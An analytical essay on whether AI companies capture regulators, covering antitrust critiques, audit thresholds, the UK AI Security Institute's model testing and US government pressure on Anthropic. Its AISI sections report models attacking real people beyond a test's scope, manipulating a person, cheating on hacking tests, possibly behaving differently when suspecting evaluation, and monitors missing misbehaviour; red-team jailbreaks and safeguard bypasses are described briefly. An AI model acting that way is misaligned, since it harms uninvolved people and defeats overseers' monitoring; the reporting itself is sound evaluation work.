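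Critics called the plan a cartel, an agreement among competitors to compete less. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to the others, but if all the leaders slow down together, none loses customers to another leader and all can spend less on research. The safety case for coordination rests on the same fact, since a company that fears losing customers won't slow down alone.

Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending they needed the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". His post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), argued that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry, and that everyone should be "deeply suspicious".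 Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Critics outside the Trump administration and rival companies included Hanley and Rao (2026), who called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, who said genuine safety work needed no exemption.

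Whether safety collaboration breaks antitrust law depends on what the companies discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing technical information about threats, which a 2014 government statement treats as unlikely to break the law, from agreeing on release dates or the pace of development. An agreement on pace is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Sacks overlooked this difference when he told the two companies that they needed no antitrust relief and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

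Five days after his post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement of this kind. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and don't claim that the safety fears are fake. The lawsuit suggests that the legal risk Amodei had in mind when he asked for a waiver was real, though it doesn't show that the companies broke the law.

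### Would small companies bear the cost?

Several of the proposed rules exempt small companies, which undermines the third premise. Anthropic's own proposal of June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that those developers would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, reserved its heaviest duty for even larger companies. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed private assessors, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Neither proposal would impose these duties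 on the $40 million start-up in the earlier example, so the large developer would gain nothing from the $20 million it paid.

Thresholds don't remove the problem. In the same example, a challenger with revenue of $600 million would pay about 3% of it, compared with 0.1% for the leader. Amuse on X, a commentator's newsletter, gives more weight to the risk of a shortage of licensed assessors, which could delay even a well-funded company. The bill's sponsors anticipated this and told a government watchdog to check the assessor market every year. The thresholds could also change. Anthropic wants to eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what a model can do, because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. The rules could then reach small laboratories unless the revenue and spending tests were kept.

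Open models need a separate argument. The columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), says Meta is the competitor with the most to lose, because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. But Meta can afford audits. An open developer would have more difficulty with a rule it could not obey however much it spent, such as an order to withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Whether safety law favours closed models therefore depends more on how legislators write such powers than on fixed costs.

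### Would large companies want the rules?

Large developers often haven't supported strict rules, which suggests that such rules don't reliably help them. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic opposed the bill in its original form. In June 2026 the technology industry was shaken by a White House plan to vet models, having counted on a hands-off approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). OpenAI had changed its position by September, when Lehane called in an essay for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four Californian bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*.

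R Street's argument can explain both support for regulation and opposition to it, because it holds that companies may also back a tolerable rule to prevent a worse one. This is plausible, but hard to test because it fits both kinds of behaviour. Looking at whether a company also supports rules that would cost it money is more informative.

Liability is a good test of this view. Erickson argues that Anthropic prefers audits to lawsuits because the cost of an audit is fixed, while liability grows with the harm a product does. But in November 2026 Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as also wanting states to remain free, in most areas, to pass stronger laws than the federal ones. Anthropic has been less consistent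 about state laws. It had circulated a draft federal bill in Congress, leaked in September, that would have overridden some state safety laws. Anthropic's lobbyist Anthony Cimino defended a narrow override in return for a strong national standard, and said the draft left state liability law in place.

### Sincere belief and commercial gain

R Street considers motive unimportant, since a rule that shuts out competitors does the same damage whether its supporters are sincere or cynical. That may be right about the damage, but Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires intent, so it doesn't cover a company that wants safer AI and happens to profit from the resulting law.

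Behaviour does not easily reveal a motive either. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. This is the kind of independent restraint that Sacks had demanded, and it presumably put Anthropic at some disadvantage. But Sacks had also argued that slowing down was good business, because customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the developer to enormous claims. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's concern had not been enough to delay Anthropic's planned share offering. In a related essay, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf granted for argument's sake that the concern was genuine but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted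 to slow. A company in that position would support much the same policy out of belief or self-interest, so the details of the policy are better evidence than its sponsor's sincerity.

### How both charges can be true

Companies in different positions want different things from the law. A leading developer of closed models that already employs safety staff can gain from compulsory audits, while developers of open models and investors in start-ups may gain from having none. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) warn in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* that without start-ups "large, deep-pocketed incumbents will control the market". They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so they have an interest too, although they do want a national transparency standard. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 mostly feared weak rules.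 Amodei had already asked the Senate in 2023 for a testing and auditing regime, as The American Conservative recounts, but a company can call for regulation in general and still press for a weak version of it.

A single bill can be criticised both as too weak and as a burden on smaller companies. The blogger thezvi, who wants stronger safety rules, argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company's draft offered too weak a federal standard to justify overriding state law. Free-market critics object to federal audits because audits burden smaller competitors. Both criticisms could be right if a bill's audits were expensive enough to hold back a mid-sized company but too lax to catch a dangerous model.

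## The view that early evaluation serves the public

Supporters of early evaluation argue that a government can't judge how dangerous a model is without testing it, and that before release only the developer can provide it. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" in a New York Times article that also ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, at which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed might call that agenda-setting, since the companies described the problem that AISI now studies. But Sunak responded by giving the government its own means of checking what they told him.

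Voluntary access also came quickly. In November 2024, a year after Sunak announced the institute, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published one of OpenAI's o1 a month later. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and Britain still has no law requiring developers to supply models for evaluation. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but the code of practice that commits signatories to give outside evaluators enough access followed only in July 2025.

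This shows that asking the companies was faster than legislating. It is harder to say whether asking also delayed legislation, as Yew and Judge's argument implies, because nobody can observe what would have happened in Britain if the companies had refused.

Testing also lets officials measure how quickly models are changing without relying on the developers' figures. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released in the spring then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

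The companies make a similar case. Anthropic credited governments with deep expertise in national security, including cybersecurity, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, arguing that no American state could match its expertise, resources and access. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, since it also wants a single national safety regime.

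### What the companies shared and fixed

AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) says the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Both companies had given the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic gave government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data on classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, while looking for ways around them. Anthropic used the findings to change its defences. NIST (2025) reported that both companies had made "concrete security improvements" because of the British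 and American tests.

All of these accounts come from the testers and the companies, and both have reason to advertise a success. The New York Times provides some outside detail. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that simulates attacks on models, said his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

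An arrangement like this gives companies a reason to share models even if ministers offer them nothing else. They get skilled security testing at public expense, from staff many of whom turned down far higher pay in industry. So a company's willingness to share its models is poor evidence that it expects a favour on copyright or regulation. But the arrangement also makes AISI partly the company's collaborator, so AISI may hesitate to embarrass it.

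### What AISI published about Mythos

The best-documented test of that worry involves Anthropic's Mythos models. AISI's chair and co-founder, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic, but after joining AISI he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The sale removed one obvious reason for leniency, but the institute still needed Anthropic's models.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public, saying the model might find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. It published its findings six days after the announcement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

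Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

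AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI warned against taking comfort from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the exercise.

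The speed and detail served the public well. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* notes that opinions on Mythos ranged from mere marketing hype to a major shift in AI, and AISI added some independent numbers to that debate. But the April findings are weak evidence of AISI's independence. They confirmed Anthropic's own claim that its model was unusually good at hacking, so a tester who wanted to please the company could have published much the same thing.

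### What AISI disclosed about the July incident

In July 2026, during an AISI hacking exercise on a simulated network, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took harmful actions against real people and organisations unconnected with the test. AISI discovered this on 28 July and a week later published its *Incident Report*, which named the models responsible. Across 122 runs of seven models, AISI counted 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

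The institute also criticised itself. It had deliberately given the models internet access, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible without going out of bounds. AISI also stressed that the developers' usual filters against hacking were switched off, so the public would not have encountered the models in this form.

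Outside experts gave similarly mixed judgements. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the incident with recent ones at AI companies and said, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice and thought AISI was right to disclose what happened, but agreed that monitoring should have been in place from the start.

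The August disclosure was only partly voluntary. A maintainer of an open-source project had already dealt with one of the models, and AISI had to tell GitHub, which hosted the project, so that the two could remove what the models had left behind. With these outsiders involved, the story would probably have come out anyway. But AISI chose how much to say, and it could have published a vaguer account without naming any developer's model.

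The follow-up in October is better evidence, because AISI could have chosen not to investigate further. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's attempts to find out why the model had acted as it did. The researchers recreated the incident in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm someone. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

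Anthropic had little reason to welcome these findings while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than any other model they tested. Six of the seven models in one comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked despite saying that this would cause harm. The exception was Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, but the researchers thought its improvement might be partly due to the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

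Anthropic cooperated. In August the company said it looked forward to working with AISI on the incident, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The two then shared findings during the investigation, and Anthropic released its own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October that AISI published its report. Anthropic described the model's manipulation of a real person as "a severe form of dishonesty" that it had never seen in its internal tests, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

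Anthropic's own results were also unflattering. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Adding a warning about real people at that stage cut the figure for Mythos 5 to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of runs, or 5% if it received explicit evidence that the people were real. The effect of the early warning is more hopeful than AISI's results. The evidence that AISI added just before the model submitted its malicious code did not stop the attack in any sample, and only an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in most of them.

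Anthropic also said in its defence that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI's report is less reassuring about such systems in general. It cites Anthropic's admission that one of its monitors would probably have missed the problem in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

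The episode counts against the simplest version of the capture theory, in which a tester keeps quiet to protect its supply of models. AISI published damaging findings in August, and the October report includes results for Mythos 5.1, which AISI had been unable to test in September. But Anthropic is unusually easy to criticise on this subject, because Amodei was publicly warning that AI agents could soon cause enormous damage, and evidence that they misbehave supports his case for regulation. A harder test would be whether a tester published a severe finding that the developer disputed, about a model the developer was advertising as safe.

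### Findings that stay private

The Star reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. It often has good reason. A New York Times reporter watched the institute's researchers bombard a chatbot with automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. The newspaper agreed, on safety grounds, not to name the system. Withholding the name may have kept people from exploiting a dangerous weakness, but it also spared the company embarrassment.

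The published record contains plenty of criticism. Besides the Mythos reports, AISI has disclosed that every model in one of its analyses sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, and it says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined. This shows that AISI can publish findings its suppliers would dislike without automatically losing access.

Publishing some findings that embarrass a developer doesn't prove that AISI publishes all of them, or even most. Three published findings could be three out of four, which would make the institute look independent, or three out of 30, which would mean it had withheld nine out of ten. The public would see the same three reports in either case. Outsiders couldn't tell the difference without knowing how many findings AISI had held back and why, and confidentiality keeps that information from them.

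Other outsiders can partly fill this gap. For the October investigation, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, the non-profit evaluator, for an independent review, which could reveal whether the published account left out something important. But METR has its own ties to the industry. It takes no money from developers, but it relies on them for early access and receives computing credits from them. Its review also covers only one incident, which AISI had already made public.

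### How much the testers can see

Developers also influence findings before anyone decides whether to publish them, because they choose which version of a model to supply, when to supply it and how much of its workings to reveal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels of access in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

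| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send prompts and read the answers, with basic documentation | Basic outside assurance and the detection of some weaknesses |
| Grey-box | Partial access to the model's internals, the ability to train it further on chosen data, and fuller documentation | A better measure of what the model can do, and of where it is vulnerable |
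| White-box | The complete model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and the developer's internal records | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

In black-box testing, evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts, their assumptions affect which ones they choose, and they may mistake the cause of what they observe. But developers have a legitimate reason to withhold deeper access, since each further level makes the model easier to steal or tamper with. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies, and Google supported the project. They considered only evaluators outside government, but the scale of access is still useful for describing AISI's position.

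On that scale, AISI seems to have grey-box access. It can test models with their safeguards off, and for the October report it read their full written reasoning, access that Hurel and colleagues place at the middle level. However, its researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. In the October investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's safety training had worked better when Mythos 5 was answering questions than when it was carrying out a long task, but they could not settle this without detailed information about the training. AISI could therefore report that the model misbehaved, but not whether a decision by Anthropic was to blame.

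Test results also depend on which version of a model the developer supplies. About a month after its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the difference. Nothing suggests that Anthropic deliberately supplied a weaker version in April, but a developer that wanted a reassuring result could do so, and the tester might not realise.

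AISI's resources also limit its results. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's cap on how much text a model could process per attempt, so AISI expected that a higher cap would have produced better scores.

eWeek points out that testing a model before release can lead to changes in its safeguards before anyone can misuse it. A later test can still find faults, but by then customers are using the product. Early access therefore helps the public most at the time when the developer is under the most pressure to launch.

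### Testing without power

Even thorough testing may reassure people more than it should if nobody has to act on the results. Hatheway (2026) makes this objection to the American plans for government review in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She argues that examining a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight and contrasts AI with medicines, whose makers must run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. She also doubts the independence of CAISI, which calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She would rather fund a network of universities and non-profits to test models and publish everything they find.

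AISI itself gives little false assurance, since it doesn't certify models as safe and its most prominent publications have been warnings. But, as Yew and Judge's argument suggests, a minister could cite the tests as a reason not to legislate, whatever the results.

Events in November 2026 gave some support to both sides. AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham had the letter published, quoted it to a parliamentary committee and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. The institute's evidence therefore influenced the prime minister's actions. But his requests to the companies were still voluntary.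 In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asked them to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation.

AISI has been less responsive to Parliament than to the prime minister. In September 2026 Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after it was requested. The committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. AISI eventually offered a date during the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament."

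The July incident overlapped with the delay and may explain some of it, and Byrne did not suggest that any company was involved. The complaint is therefore about accountability rather than capture. But the case for early evaluation depends on AISI testing models on the public's behalf, and MPs are among the few people outside government who can question it about the work it keeps private.

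## The view that governments, not companies, hold the upper hand

AISI cannot make a company share a model, but in 2026 the American government showed that it could make a company withdraw one. Some analysts conclude that governments have more power than companies, the reverse of the usual account of capture. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary on the American restrictions of June 2026, argues that a government can also demand what companies offer voluntarily. It warns of an unusual kind of capture, in which the government can reshape companies' products one at a time because the industry has no shared standard for access and each company bargains with Washington alone.

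### Rent extraction

In Stigler's theory, industries seek regulation and politicians supply it, creating rents, the economists' term for profits above what a competitive market would allow. In *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987), the American legal scholar Fred McChesney described how politicians can also take a share of what an industry already has. They threaten it with a costly measure, then accept something in return for dropping it. The threat works best against companies with large investments that they can't move elsewhere.

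Suppose a proposed rule would cost a company $50 million, and an official lets the company know that the government would drop the rule in return for a concession worth $20 million. The company agrees. It is $30 million better off than under the rule, but $20 million worse off than if nobody had proposed it. An outsider would see the company give the government something and the rule disappear, as they would after a successful bribe. To tell the two apart, the outsider would need to know who initiated the exchange.

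McChesney's main complaint about earlier theories was that they treated politicians as passive brokers, according to a review of his later book for the Independent Institute. He meant his model to supplement Stigler's, so a government could extract concessions from one company and do favours for another. An official may also threaten a costly measure because a product is dangerous. That would fit the older view that governments regulate to correct market failures, a view that *A New Economic Theory of Regulation* traces to the American railway law of 1887. Evidence of extraction therefore has to show that the threat depended more on the concession than on the danger.

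### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

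Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

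At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. No American company had received the designation before, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Talks continued, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official leading the negotiations emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

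Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the government had denied the company a fair process and had no basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She also noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable.

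The appeals court in Washington disagreed on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law before them did not require Anthropic to have a bad motive. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

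Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

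An official who names both the penalty and the concession that would avert it is doing what McChesney described. The dispute fits his theory less well in two ways. First, the Pentagon was a customer, and Lin accepted that it could choose any supplier it liked. But the attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work went beyond ordinary bargaining. Second, the threat failed to win the concession, although the government has since made its demand general policy. According to Chatham House, a national security directive on 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

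### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the text. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

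Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a problem. As the company understood it, someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said the American government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but if its account of the testing is right, weeks of cooperation with government testers did not protect it from the suspension order.

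The background to the decision comes mostly from press reports. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials that his company's researchers had found the weakness. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, as Gizmodo pointed out, so this was not simply a competitor informing on its rival. According to 9to5Mac, an unnamed official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release. The administration also says that Anthropic did not respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

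The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet his order applied to all foreign nationals. American law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe this access as releasing the technology. The government would probably reply that a competitor could send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a danger Anthropic itself has warned about. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

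The government relented in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls. Both models were available again the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short.

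Here the threat did produce concessions. Anthropic had strong reasons to make them because it had filed for a share offering after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) noted that open hostility with the administration or the risk of another shutdown could hinder that offering. But commitments to find and report security problems plausibly benefit the public, and an official who sincerely feared the flaw would have asked for much the same. The commitment on future models is better evidence of extraction, because it went beyond the flaw that had prompted the order and left Anthropic under a continuing threat.

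### How AISI lost and recovered access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. For the first time, AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, although comparable American bodies had access. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, only the week before, ahead of its release.

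AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the GPT-6 Astra test in a letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who had complained about the institute's slow replies. He also relayed Anthropic's statement that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so the company hadn't singled out Britain, but he didn't explain the decision.

A possible explanation emerged later that month. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed senior US official said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

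A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, according to a Bloomberg story that appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. The Indian Express noted that British ministers never publicly confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

These accounts leave it unclear whether Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos 5.1 or the American government asked it to. A policy that applied to every new frontier model would have covered Mythos 5.1. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at almost the same time, so either American testers had already cleared that model or the policy was looser than the official claimed. Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy, which is also hard to reconcile with the official's version. Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 without being asked because of what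 happened in June. It had promised to cooperate on future models and faced new export controls if it didn't.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Telegraph, he had lobbied for the American reversal. In his speech he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to another Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. By the time AISI reported on the July incident later in October, it had also tested Mythos 5.1.

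### Access given under threat

In June Anthropic offered the American government expanded early access to its models to end the dispute over export controls, according to ITPro. This was the closest thing in these episodes to a trade involving model testing, and it ran in the opposite direction from the one critics suspect. Anthropic received no subsidy or favourable law in return, only permission to sell products it had been selling two weeks earlier. McChesney's theory predicts this kind of deal, but someone who knew only that Anthropic had shared models and Washington had then relaxed a rule could easily see it as a favour.

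Other companies may have learned from Anthropic's treatment. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree* argues that most AI companies would rather sign deals with the government than go through what Anthropic did. The three companies' testing agreements with CAISI became public in May, a day after a report that the White House was considering tighter oversight. The timing alone doesn't prove that they signed out of fear. They also stood to gain free security testing, and OpenAI had agreed to share models with the same body in 2024, long before the Pentagon dispute.

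### Pressure on one company can favour another

When a government punishes one developer, rivals can take its business. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and both OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. RUSI's commentary says that giving the government early access can also become a commercial "moat", because it helps trusted companies win public contracts. Stigler thought industries wanted to use the state's power to coerce against their competitors. In this case, that power was available to any developer willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

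For this to be capture, however, a rival would have had to cause the punishment, and nothing in the court record shows that one did. Much of the industry sided with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a supporting brief from TechNet and three other technology trade associations, and another from a group of OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. The associations may have thought that a precedent allowing the government to blacklist a supplier would hurt their members more than Anthropic's lost contracts would help them.

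The government's advantage over Anthropic also had limits. Anthropic gave the court evidence that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, yet it still refused the Pentagon's terms and won in California. Officials also still wanted its technology, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos while the ban was in force. Each side depended on the other, though only the government could threaten prosecution.

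### Strong on security, pliant on commerce

A government that can order a model offline may still yield to the industry on other matters. Lobbying reportedly cut the review period in the June executive order from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House. Trump has also rejected calls for a coordinated approach to regulation. His administration has been hard on individual companies but has not set binding rules for the industry as a whole.

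This combination limits what the three episodes can prove. They all concern national security, where the American executive has unusual powers and courts often defer to it. On copyright or state safety laws, Congress, judges and state legislatures also have a say, and companies have more places to press their case. The industry could have captured policy on those subjects even if everything in this account of Mythos is true.

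A government can overpower a company without serving the public. Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Such punishment harms public debate, regardless of its effect on security. If companies learn to stay quiet about how the military uses AI, the public loses warnings from people who know the models well.

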